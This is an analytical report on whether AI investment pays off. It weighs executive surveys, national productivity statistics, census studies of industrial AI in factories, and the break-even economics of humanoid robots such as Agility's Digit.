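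The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. They may be optimistic, like the engineers in METR's 2025 trial who believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Employees may also save time that never turns into sales. Repeating the survey after 2026 would help settle this. An implied gain near 1.8% would support the delay explanation, and one that stayed at 0.6% would suggest the executives had been too optimistic.

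Yotzov and colleagues found smaller effects. In their survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the past three years. The average gain for the whole period was 0.29%, a figure that depends on the answers of about one firm in nine. The executives chose among five categories, and the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, so an executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might well have answered "no impact." The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

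Light use explains much of this. In December 2025, American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI makes those hours 20% more productive, output over a 40-hour week rises by only 0.9%.

A small gain can still be worth paying for, because most firms spend little. The median company in the earlier version of the Baslandze survey had revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, or about $390,000 per employee. A 0.6% gain would add about $2,340 per employee. Firms with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026, so the gain would cover that spending if the firm kept at least 15 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after its other costs. Time that staff spend learning to use AI would raise that threshold.

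Most of this spending goes to subscriptions, services and training, which accountants treat as running costs rather than capital. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the implied gain to capital deepening and the rest to revenue-based total factor productivity. That productivity measure does not subtract the cost of subscriptions, so some of the gain it captures is not profit.

The firms with the largest gains tended to use AI to develop products or reach customers rather than to cut costs. Some of the extra revenue may have come from sales that competitors lost, in which case the economy as a whole gained little.

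### Offices and factories

Executives in both surveys reported larger gains from AI in office-based industries than in physical ones such as manufacturing. American executives reported implied gains in 2025 of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. In Britain, the largest reported gains over three years were 0.8% in information and communications and 0.5% in professional and scientific firms, though there was some gain in every sector. These results contradict the view that the real gains lie mainly in physical industries while office work mostly uses up tokens, at least for AI as firms were using it at the end of 2025.

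Manufacturing's lower figure may partly reflect fewer adopters, because the sector averages include firms that had not invested in AI, and more of the high-skill firms had. The surveys therefore don't show that a factory gets less from each dollar it spends on AI. Most manufacturers in these surveys were probably using AI in the office. Across the four countries, 41% of firms used it to generate text, but only 9% used robotics and 3% autonomous vehicles, so the surveys are poor evidence about what AI can do on a production line.

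Official statistics for whole industries fit the executives' answers but add little to them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that labor productivity rose in only 39 of 80 US manufacturing industries in 2025. These figures reflect everything that happened in an industry, from new machines to falling orders. The bureau's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* shows that total factor productivity rose by 6.0% in retail and 0.8% in information that year, and fell by 0.3% in manufacturing. These differences don't show how much AI helped each sector.

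### What national productivity figures include

US labor productivity was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives 3.6% for the same quarter because it uses an annualized rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept rising at that quarter's pace. Productivity rose about 0.9% during the quarter itself. In manufacturing, the annualized rate was 0.3%.

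The yearly figure is the better guide, since a single quarter can swing widely. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other effects. A company that hired too many people after the pandemic and then stopped hiring will report higher output per hour as its sales grow, whether or not anyone there uses AI.

National figures also mix the AI industry with its customers. A chip designer or cloud company can double its sales with few extra employees, which raises national output per hour for a time even if its customers gain nothing. To find gains outside the industry, an analyst would have to exclude AI companies and check over several years whether output per hour grew faster in the industries that use AI more.

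### Brynjolfsson's take-off

The best-known case that AI's effect on productivity is already visible comes from a February 2026 Financial Times article by Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped develop the idea of the productivity J-curve. His evidence, as reported by Fortune (2026), was that statisticians had cut their estimate of the jobs the United States added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, yet output was still growing at a healthy pace. Producing that output with fewer workers than first estimated means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase," the rising part of the J-curve.

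Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*, quotes Brynjolfsson's description of high output with much less labor as "the hallmark of productivity growth." This is true, but the jobs revision can account for little of the 2.7% productivity growth. It removed 403,000 jobs from the statistics, about 0.3% of all US jobs, which adds at most about 0.3 points to productivity growth. Most of the rise was already in the data before the revision, and the revision doesn't show what caused it.

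Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the gains largely predate the AI boom. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he attributes them to a decade of automation, capital spending and cost discipline, including slower hiring after the pandemic. A decade of automation does not easily explain a sudden acceleration in 2025, but slower hiring could, because it would raise output per worker at about the right time.

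Another reply, quoted by Slashdot, is that since ChatGPT's release, sectors where more than 10% of firms use AI have hired recent graduates at about the same rate as other sectors. If AI were the main reason companies needed fewer workers, the sectors that use it more should have cut hiring more. But graduate hiring is only a small part of employment, and a firm can raise productivity by selling more without hiring fewer people.

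Total factor productivity is a more serious problem for Brynjolfsson's case. It grew by 0.8% in 2025, and its growth slowed in each of the last two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital grew by 2.7% in 2025 and labor by 1.1%, so part of the rise in output per hour came from giving workers more equipment. Supporters of the J-curve expect total factor productivity to be weak while firms invest, because statisticians do not count much of the work of retraining and reorganizing as output. But its growth should speed up in a harvest phase.

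The executive surveys allow a rough estimate of how much AI contributed. By Brynjolfsson's figures, productivity growth in 2025 was 1.3 points above its ten-year average. Baslandze and colleagues found a gain of 0.6%, which would explain a little under half of that difference. Yotzov and colleagues found a gain of 0.29%, which would explain about a fifth, even if all of it had come in 2025. Both surveys leave out most of the AI industry and companies too new to be in the samples. AI may therefore have contributed to the acceleration in 2025 without being its main cause.

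Productivity growth since then has not settled the argument. Productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, above the ten-year average but below Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025. He had cautioned that productivity figures are "famously volatile."

Forecasts differ even more than estimates of past gains. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, while a forecast cited by Yotzov and colleagues puts the gain in labor productivity at 1.5 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the saving on that work. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75%. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, notes that Acemoglu based his 2024 argument on the tasks that models were meant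 to perform at the time. Agents can now do far more, so the same method would probably give a higher number today. But greater capability raises productivity only where firms use it, and at 1.8 hours a week, most employees were still using AI very little.

### Labor's share of income

A country can become more productive without its workers gaining much. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production, in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. The share can fall even when pay rises. If total income grows by 5% and pay by 3%, a 50% share falls to about 49%.

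Labor's share began falling long before current AI, although a decline is also what one would expect if AI were replacing workers and its owners were keeping the savings. On a different measure, the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001 and reached 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Daco thinks AI has concentrated profits in fewer companies, and it may also have sped up the decline in labor's share in the last few years. To establish that AI sped up the decline, researchers would have to show that labor's share fell faster at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms that do not.

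## Measuring the return in factories

The executive surveys are weak evidence about AI on the production line. A factory can measure the return more directly than an office, because it already counts the units it makes, the parts it scraps, the hours its machines stand idle and the energy it buys.

*From Artificial to Embodied and Physical Intelligence in Smart Manufacturing* lists the main uses of AI in manufacturing, four of which concern running a plant. In inspection, a camera photographs each part and a model picks out the defective ones. In predictive maintenance, sensors record a machine's vibration, heat and pressure, and a model estimates whether the machine will fail in the coming weeks, so a crew can repair it during a planned stop. Scheduling software decides which orders run on which machines. Process control adjusts settings such as temperature while a machine runs.

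These systems can need very little compute. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) describes a model that predicts failures up to 30 days ahead. Training it took about 52 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, which would cost roughly $100 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for the newer H100. The sensors, which supply 81 streams of data from each machine, presumably cost far more.

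### Output that a plant can count

A common measure of a machine's output is overall equipment effectiveness (OEE). Suppose a machine runs for 90% of its planned hours, works at 95% of its full speed and makes 98% of its parts correctly. Its OEE is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. A manager who knows what a good part earns can convert a change in OEE into dollars.

The conversion fails if the machine isn't the bottleneck, because a faster press then adds only to the pile of unfinished stock.

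A plant can often count saved labor too. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) examines machines that inspect circuit boards. These machines often reject good boards, which a person then has to recheck. Suppose a line makes 10,000 boards a day and the machine wrongly rejects 2% of them. Rechecking those 200 boards at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. A model that halves the false alarms without letting more faulty boards through saves more than three hours a day.

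The cause of a change in output is harder to establish. Poland and colleagues' model covered 72 machines in nine plants. On machines it had not seen in training, about 82% of its 30-day warnings were correct, and it caught about 80% of the cases in which a fault followed. Over 24 months, the company's production efficiency rose from 78.38% to 90.23%. Poland and colleagues decline to attribute this rise to the model, because the company also changed its maintenance schedules, working practices and production processes, and no plant went without the system for comparison, which introducing it at different times in different plants would have provided.

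*Robust Short-Term OEE Forecasting in Industry 4.0 via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) reports a 7.4% improvement in average OEE after a plant began using AI forecasts, but it has the same weakness because it compares the plant only with its own past performance.

### From test data to a running plant

Many of the best industrial results come from recorded data or simulations. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes work with LG Electronics that used AI to find better ranges for the settings of a machine that molds plastic parts. The defect rate in the test data fell from 1.00% to 0.21% in one comparison and 0.13% in another. Even if live production matched the first figure, the saving could be small. On a million parts that cost $2 each, 7,900 fewer defects would save $15,800.

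*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports an energy saving of about 4% for a factory's compressed air system, compared with the controller the factory already used. That is a good baseline, but the researchers tested the AI on recorded operating data.

A research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt shows why that matters. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, compare an AI controller for the factory's heating network with the usual controller, which follows fixed rules:

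| | Fixed rules | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost in a 90-day simulation | 8.8 cents per kWh | 7.2 cents per kWh |
| Operating cost in a three-day real test | 8.3 cents per kWh | 8.6 cents per kWh |
| Shortfall from target temperature in the real test | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |

The AI cut costs by 18% in the simulation but raised them by almost 4% in the real system, where it also supplied heat less reliably. It had no forecasts of demand or energy prices, and it left one of the two units that generate both heat and electricity switched off throughout. The result shows that a plant shouldn't budget for the simulated saving. It doesn't establish that the AI would cost more over a year, because the test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions.

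*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a working installation at Silverline, a kitchen appliance maker. Operators spent 82% less time looking at components after a robot arm and camera took over much of the inspection. The value of that reduction depends on how long they spent before. It saves more than three hours a day if they spent four hours, but only about eight minutes if they spent ten minutes. The researchers therefore tie the economic case to the number and mix of products, and to continued spending on training data.

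### Census data on American plants

The most detailed evidence on manufacturing as a whole comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson et al., 2025). The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants for 2021, and linked the answers from about 28,500 plants to records of output, staff and equipment. A second dataset records AI use in 2017 at about 55,000 manufacturing firms, along with the firms' results before and after that year.

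About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021. About 43% of managers gave cost as a reason for avoiding or delaying it, and 28% saw no use for it in their plant.

The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. They then used three methods to estimate how productivity changes when the index is one standard deviation higher.

The first compares plants with one another. Before adjustment for other differences, plants with more AI had about 10% more value added (sales less the cost of materials and other purchases), but they also tended to be larger. After adjustment for size, industry, equipment, management and other software, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower at plants with more AI.

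The second method compares each firm in 2017 with itself in 2012, when the researchers assume almost nobody used AI. Firms that adopted more AI had 2.6% lower sales and 1.9% lower value added than they would otherwise have had.

The third looks for something that changes a plant's use of AI without affecting its productivity in any other way. McElheran and colleagues chose the manager's answer to whether a lack of AI expertise was holding the plant back. Most managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, so their employers had probably not hired them for AI skills. The calculation for labor productivity works like this:

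1. Plants whose managers did not report this obstacle had an AI index 0.083 standard deviations higher than similar plants.
2. Their value added was about 6% lower.
3. If AI explains the whole difference, a full standard deviation, which is 12 times as much AI, would lower labor productivity by about 54% after compounding.

The same method gives a 44% loss of total factor productivity after accounting for equipment. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports a loss of about 60 points, a figure taken from an earlier draft.

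The estimated 44% loss applies to plants that took up AI only because expertise was no obstacle, about 3% of the sample, and not to a typical factory. The estimate scales up a small difference 12-fold, which magnifies any error by the same amount. A manager probably has to look into AI seriously before noticing a lack of expertise, and managers who do that may run better plants. If their plants were 1% more productive for that reason, the estimated loss would be about 12 points too large before compounding.

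The researchers tested for this kind of error in workshops that make varied products to order and in firms with a single plant, two groups where the manager's answer did not predict AI use. The answer did not clearly predict productivity in either group, which is reassuring, but the test is weak because both margins of error are wide enough to include the same 6% gap.

An early loss still looks likely, because three methods with different weaknesses all show one. For a typical adopter, 1% to 2% is a more sensible guess than 44%. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because survey answers measure AI use imprecisely, which pulls the first two estimates toward zero.

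### The gains by 2021

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5%. Revenue grew 0.5% more and labor productivity 0.3% more. Among younger plants, the gain in labor productivity was about 2%.

These gains are the rising part of the J-curve, but for the average firm they are small compared with the fall. In the same dataset, AI use had lowered sales by 2.6% by 2017, so an extra 0.5% of growth recovered less than a fifth of the loss. The later figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, including any that adopted AI and lost money. McElheran and colleagues accept that their estimates of the later gains are therefore probably too high. They could not identify when the average adopter came out ahead.

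### Unfinished stock, robots and job cuts

Measured productivity can fall partly because official figures leave out much of the investment in retraining and reorganization. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Brynjolfsson and others that corrected US figures for this investment and found total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level by 2017.

McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses in factories were mostly real. Their third method found three physical changes at plants that used more AI:

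- Unfinished stock grew by about $2.9 million more. A plant may keep extra parts between steps, or run the old line alongside the new one, until it trusts the new system.
- The number of industrial robots rose by about half. Once one step goes faster, the plant may have to automate the next.
- Employment fell by about 43%, as the plant replaced workers or reorganized their jobs.

Profit also fell by about $11 million, roughly the annual profit of an average plant in the sample. These results are consistent with McElheran's comment to MIT Sloan that "AI isn’t plug-and-play." All these figures, like the 44%, scale up small differences, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

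Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. Their total factor productivity fell by an estimated 68% under the third method, while younger plants had no measurable loss. Older plants also gave up management practices that had worked for them, such as having production workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the targets. The researchers estimate that the loss of these practices explains about half of the older plants' productivity loss. A worker who used to report when a machine sounded wrong may stop once a model monitors it, and the plant then loses that knowledge before the model can replace it.

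Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow seemed to lose less, probably because steady production gives a model more consistent data to learn from. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less, but firms competing on low prices did not.

A company with several plants can underestimate the return on AI if it measures only the plant that installed it. Plants in the same firms as AI-using plants had about 40% higher labor productivity in the scaled-up estimates, perhaps because they could apply lessons from the first plant.

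All of this evidence predates generative AI. The plant survey covers 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The study supports the view that industrial prediction systems can pay off after an early loss, at least in younger firms. It does not show that spending on tokens pays off, even in factories.

### Japanese machinery workers

*Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Morikawa, 2026) provides newer evidence that includes generative AI. Morikawa surveyed 1,609 workers in Japan's machinery industry in November 2024 and again a year later. The share who used AI at work rose from 14% to 34%. Users were more likely to be in their 30s or 40s, well educated and well paid. About 40% of users applied it to research and development and only 19% to managing production, so the study mostly covers manufacturers' offices and laboratories.

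Morikawa asked users what share of their tasks they did with AI and how much more efficient it made them at those tasks. He multiplied the two answers to get each person's overall gain.

In 2025, the average user did 11.5% of tasks with AI and reported an efficiency gain of 18.8% on those tasks. Multiplying these averages gives an overall gain of 2.2%, but the average overall gain was 3.4% because people who used AI for more tasks also tended to gain more on each. For example, a worker who uses AI for 20% of tasks and gains 30% on them is 6% more productive overall, while a worker who uses it for 2% of tasks and gains 10% is 0.2% more productive. Their average overall gain is 3.1%, but multiplying their average share of tasks (11%) by their average gain on those tasks (20%) gives 2.2%. Half of all users gained 1% or less overall.

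Morikawa estimates that AI raised labor productivity in the industry by 1.1% in 2025, up from 0.7% in 2024, across all workers, including those who did not use it. More than 80% of that increase came from new users. People who used AI in both years gained 6.0% on average in 2025 and new users gained 1.9%, which suggests that workers with the most to gain start first and that users improve with practice. He projects a further rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year if users keep improving at the same rate.

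These figures depend on workers' own estimates, which were unreliable in METR's 2025 trial, and they leave out the cost of the AI. But even the median gain of 1% is worth $500 a year for a worker paid $50,000, if the employer makes good use of the time saved.

Morikawa suggests that better research could matter more than saved labor. The industry spends about 20% of its value added on research and development. If that spending earns 30% a year and AI raises the return by a fifth, to 36%, annual productivity growth rises by 1.2 percentage points. A fifth is a generous assumption, because users reported gains of about that size only on the tasks they did with AI. If AI made research 3.4% more effective, in line with the average gain across all of a user's tasks, growth would rise by 0.2 points.

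### Two years of losses

Suppose a plant installs a predictive maintenance system. It pays for sensors, training and lost production in the first year, and the savings build up slowly. The timing resembles the one assumed in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, where most costs fall in the first 12 to 18 months and the gains arrive over 24 to 42 months. The table shows one version that works and one that fails, in thousands of dollars:

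| Year | Costs | Savings if it works | Net | Savings if it fails | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | −800 | 0 | −800 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | −200 | 100 | −200 |
| 3 | 200 | 500 | +300 | 100 | −100 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | +600 | 100 | −100 |
| 5 | 200 | 800 | +600 | 100 | −100 |
| Total | 1,700 | 2,200 | +500 | 400 | −1,300 |

The successful project loses $1 million in the first two years but makes $500,000 overall after five. Money that arrives later is worth less, because the company could have invested it elsewhere. Discounted at 10% a year, the $500,000 is worth about $115,000 in today's money, and the failing project loses about $1.1 million.

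At the end of the second year, the two projects have identical accounts, and either manager can say that the gains are still to come. That argument is hard to reject by then because most of the money has been spent. Continuing for three more years is worth about $1.2 million, valued at that date, if the project works, and costs about $250,000 if it fails, so continuing makes sense if the chance of success is above about 17%. Starting the project made sense only if the chance of success was at least about 89%, even with a plan to stop after two years if it was failing.

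A low threshold for continuing is reasonable once, but a manager can use the same argument after the third and fourth years. Each extra year of the failing project costs $100,000, which looks small next to the $1 million already spent.

### Telling a slow start from a failure

A maintenance system saves money only after it issues correct warnings, crews act on them, and unplanned stops become rarer. The plant can count all three every month. If crews find a real fault after 30% of warnings in the first quarter and 60% in the third, the project is improving, even if it still loses money. If the figure stays at 30%, or crews have stopped checking, more time alone is unlikely to help.

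The temporary costs should also shrink. Extra unfinished stock and a backup line are sensible in the first months, but if a plant still needs them after 18 months, its staff don't trust the system. In an older plant, McElheran and colleagues' results suggest watching whether workers still review performance figures and know their targets. If they no longer do, productivity may fall even when the model's predictions are good.

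Installing the system on a second line gives another early test. The second installation should take less time and money than the first, because staff have already solved some of the problems. A plant that leaves a third line unchanged for a while can also see whether stops are falling everywhere for another reason, such as a new maintenance chief.

A delay in the full savings is a reason to redo the calculation, even if the other signs are good. If the savings in the successful project arrived one year later, its gain of $115,000 would become a loss of about $390,000 over the same five years.

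## Working out what a robot's useful hour costs

Some investors expect the largest return on AI to come from machines that move and handle things, often called physical AI. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo, 2026) calls it "the real AI revolution." Asséo invests in the field and helps sell robots in Europe.

A buyer can test the claim for a single robot by dividing its total cost by its useful hours, the hours it spends on work that somebody would otherwise have to do. The result depends heavily on the kind of robot and how much the site uses it.

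### Arms, carts and humanoids

A conventional industrial robot is usually an arm fixed in one place that repeats programmed movements to do a task such as welding a car body. It typically has four to six directions of movement (Brady, 2026, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*). Most are so large and fast that companies have to fence them off from workers (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. AI mainly adds the ability to see, so an arm with a camera and a model that recognizes objects can pick up parts that don't always arrive in the same position.

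Warehouse robots are wheeled machines that carry shelves, boxes or pallets. Older ones follow fixed routes, while newer ones use AI to recognize obstacles and choose their own routes.

Humanoids have arms and either legs or a wheeled base, and some have more than 100 directions of movement. They are meant to work in buildings designed for people and to switch between jobs. AI matters most for humanoids because nobody can program all their movements in advance. Asséo describes a system used by Figure, a Californian robot maker. One layer keeps the robot balanced, another turns what it sees into actions such as grasping, and a third plans.

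Balance has improved fastest. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, faster than the human record, then crashed into a barrier because it could not stop. Hands are further behind. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger, reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use.

### Why estimates run from $2 to over $35

*Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) collects three estimates of a robot's hourly cost: $2 from Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments.

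The $2 an hour is a forecast for robots that Roland Berger expects will cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. The firm's press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), calls it a running cost, which excludes the price of the machine. A $25,000 robot that works 10,000 hours over its life would add $2.50 an hour. The gap between the forecast and today's prices is larger. Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, plans to charge buyers of its next model $36,000 a year for software and maintenance alone. That is $18 an hour for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, or about one shift.

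Estimates near JPMorgan's depend on the robot working steadily. In Minevich's example, a $90,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour, or about $12 with maintenance and other expenses. If it works only 1,000 hours a year, the machine alone costs $18 an hour. The highest figures come from sites where robots did useful work for a small share of their available hours and people supervised them closely.

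### Break-even for a Digit

Agility published its planned prices in September 2026, when it filed to join the stock market. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives the terms for the next model, Digit 5, over an assumed life of five years:

| | Buying | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $200,000 | Included in the fee |
| Deployment | $20,000 | $25,000 |
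| Yearly fees, five years | $180,000 | $510,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $535,000 |
| Cost per hour at 2,000 hours a year | $40.00 | $53.50 |

These are the customer's costs. Agility expects to spend about $150,000 on parts for each robot at first, according to Sankar (2026) in *Agility Robotics*.

Agility puts the full cost of a worker at about $30 an hour. A bought robot costs $80,000 a year, so it has to do 2,667 hours of a worker's job a year to break even, and a rented one has to do 3,567. Sankar, an investor, puts the cost of a US warehouse worker lower, at $24 to $28 an hour. At $25, a bought robot's break-even point rises to 3,200 hours a year.

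All of this assumes that a robot works as fast as a person. In general:

Break-even hours a year = robot's yearly cost ÷ (worker's hourly cost × robot's output as a share of the worker's)

Estimates of that share vary widely. JPMorgan thinks it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. Morgan Stanley made the opposite assumption for a future robot, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, reached 96% of the human rate in warehouse test tasks, as 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports. Applied to Digit's prices and a $30 worker, these shares give:

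| One robot does the work of | Break-even hours a year, buying | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers (Morgan Stanley) | 1,333 | 1,783 |
| One worker | 2,667 | 3,567 |
| 0.96 of a worker (Apollo's tests) | 2,778 | 3,715 |
| Half a worker (JPMorgan) | 5,333 | 7,133 |

By JPMorgan's estimate, most warehouses could not break even on Digit. Agility is designing the next model to work up to 20 hours a day. If it never waited for work, a site open five days a week could use it for up to 5,200 hours a year, just short of what a buyer would need to break even. A renter would need to use it almost 20 hours a day, every day of the year, to break even.

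The table also leaves out supervision. Suppose one employee on $30 an hour supervises five robots, which adds $6 to each robot's hourly cost. If a robot matches a worker, the buyer's break-even rises from 2,667 to 3,333 hours. If it does half a worker's job, break-even rises to 8,889 hours, which is more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

Cheaper robots would help, but the total cost would fall proportionally less than the purchase price. IDTechEx, a market research company, forecasts that the average humanoid will sell for about $37,000 by 2030. If Digit's price fell that far and its other charges stayed the same, it would cost $237,000 over five years, with software and maintenance making up three quarters of that. The robot would then break even at 1,580 hours if it matched a worker's output, or 3,160 if it did half as much.

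A shortage of workers is a better argument for paying today's prices. Patrick Kelleher, chief executive of the logistics company GXO, told Brady that a quarter of warehouse staff leave each year and that GXO can't find enough people. If nobody will take a job, an hour of robot work is worth whatever the company loses by leaving it undone, which may be well over $30. A manager who makes this argument should be able to show which shifts went unfilled.

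### A hundred thousand totes

GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, is the best-known commercial site for humanoid robots. Agility's humanoid, Digit, lifts plastic boxes called totes from wheeled robots and places them on conveyors there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The commercial contract began in June 2024, and Digit had moved 100,000 totes by November 2025.

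钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculates that, over the 17 months, that total averages about 196 totes a day for the whole site, while a skilled worker moves dozens an hour. At 50 an hour, one worker would move 196 totes in about four hours.

GXO's bill is not public, but the planned rent for Digit 5 allows a rough estimate. At that price, one robot would have cost about $1.70 a tote over the 17 months. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO, which would have cost about $5 a tote. A worker who costs $30 an hour and moves 50 totes in that time costs 60 cents a tote. The robots' count may be low because the site had few totes for them to lift, not because Digit is slow, but the customer pays the same rent in either case.

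Agility's comparison with workers is much more favorable to the robot because it assumes far more hours of work. A rented Digit costs about $14 an hour, less than half the cost of a worker, if it runs 20 hours a day all year. 钛媒体 points out that if such a robot produced a fifth of a worker's output per hour, each unit of its work would cost 2.3 times as much as a worker's.

### What Agility has sold

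Agility had sales of $1.78 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million. The loss is weak evidence about humanoids in general, because about $92 million went to research and development, much of it presumably for robots that Agility has yet to sell. The cost of what it did sell is more worrying. 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) puts it at $4.47 million, two and a half times the sales.

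Nearly two thirds of the sales went to related parties, which Sankar identifies as Agility's investors. Rental and other deployment services brought in at most $213,349. Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026, and its total revenue was only $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

The company also reports more than $300 million in orders, all from a single three-year contract for 1,000 robots that depends on Agility meeting agreed milestones and specifications. The customer is another related party, which receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. As in the circular deals between AI companies, the customer is paying partly for a stake in the supplier, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected warehouse.

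Agility counts more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites. That is about 32 years of single-shift work, which is useful experience for a young product but very little for an industry. Some reports treat all nine sites as active, but 智东西 describes them as in use or soon to be. Some of the operating hours may also not be useful, since a robot can be running while it waits for the next tote.

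Investors are paying for growth that has not happened yet. Rojas (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* that Agility's November listing and related financing raised about $465 million, roughly 260 times the company's 2025 sales.

A supplier can lose money while its customers gain, so the customers' results matter more. Kelleher has said GXO has earned no return on its humanoids so far and expects one in a couple of years. GXO is still extending its use of Digit to two more US warehouses (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). A repeat order from a customer that knows the product is the best sign in Agility's favor, because it shows that GXO expects a return. A warehouse operator short of staff also has reason to pay to start early.

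These results contradict the claim that the return on AI already comes from humanoids. They don't establish whether it comes from physical AI as a whole, because most working robots are not humanoids.

### Gains from older robots

The evidence is much stronger for conventional industrial robots. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed individual Spanish manufacturers and found that those that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years.

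Better-run firms tend to adopt robots first, as they do with AI, and the Spanish researchers tried to correct for this. They also found that firms without robots lost jobs, so adopters probably gained some of their extra output by taking sales from rivals. Both studies cover robots that mostly repeated fixed movements on high-volume lines. The results support buying proven machines for steady work, but they are little help in judging a humanoid that moves between jobs.

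Amazon has more experience with robots than any other warehouse operator, but its savings are hard to verify. The New York Times reported in October 2025 on internal documents in which Amazon estimated that its most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without the automation. The estimate is Amazon's own and leaves out the cost of the machines.

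Forecasts of the saving per item differ widely. The forecast in the same documents was about 30 cents by 2027. A broker cited by FNArena (2025) expected Amazon's newest robotic warehouses to save 60 cents to $1.20, which is 20% to 40% of a cost of about $3. Either saving would add up to a large sum over billions of items. Wheeled robots, not humanoids, do most of this work at Amazon and Walmart.

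### Humanoids in factories

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Figure measured this itself and did not compare the cost with that of a worker or a conventional robot arm. The trial lasted about 11 months, so the robots worked roughly half the hours per year that a Digit buyer would need to break even, though a trial need not run at full capacity. The trial showed that the robots could do the job, but not whether BMW should pay for it.

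Some Chinese results look better. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial and cut the time to make a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. If that step was the bottleneck, the line could make about 40% more components an hour. But eight hours is too short to reveal breakdowns or wear on the robot's hands. The saving also depends on whether a person or an older machine took the 18 seconds.

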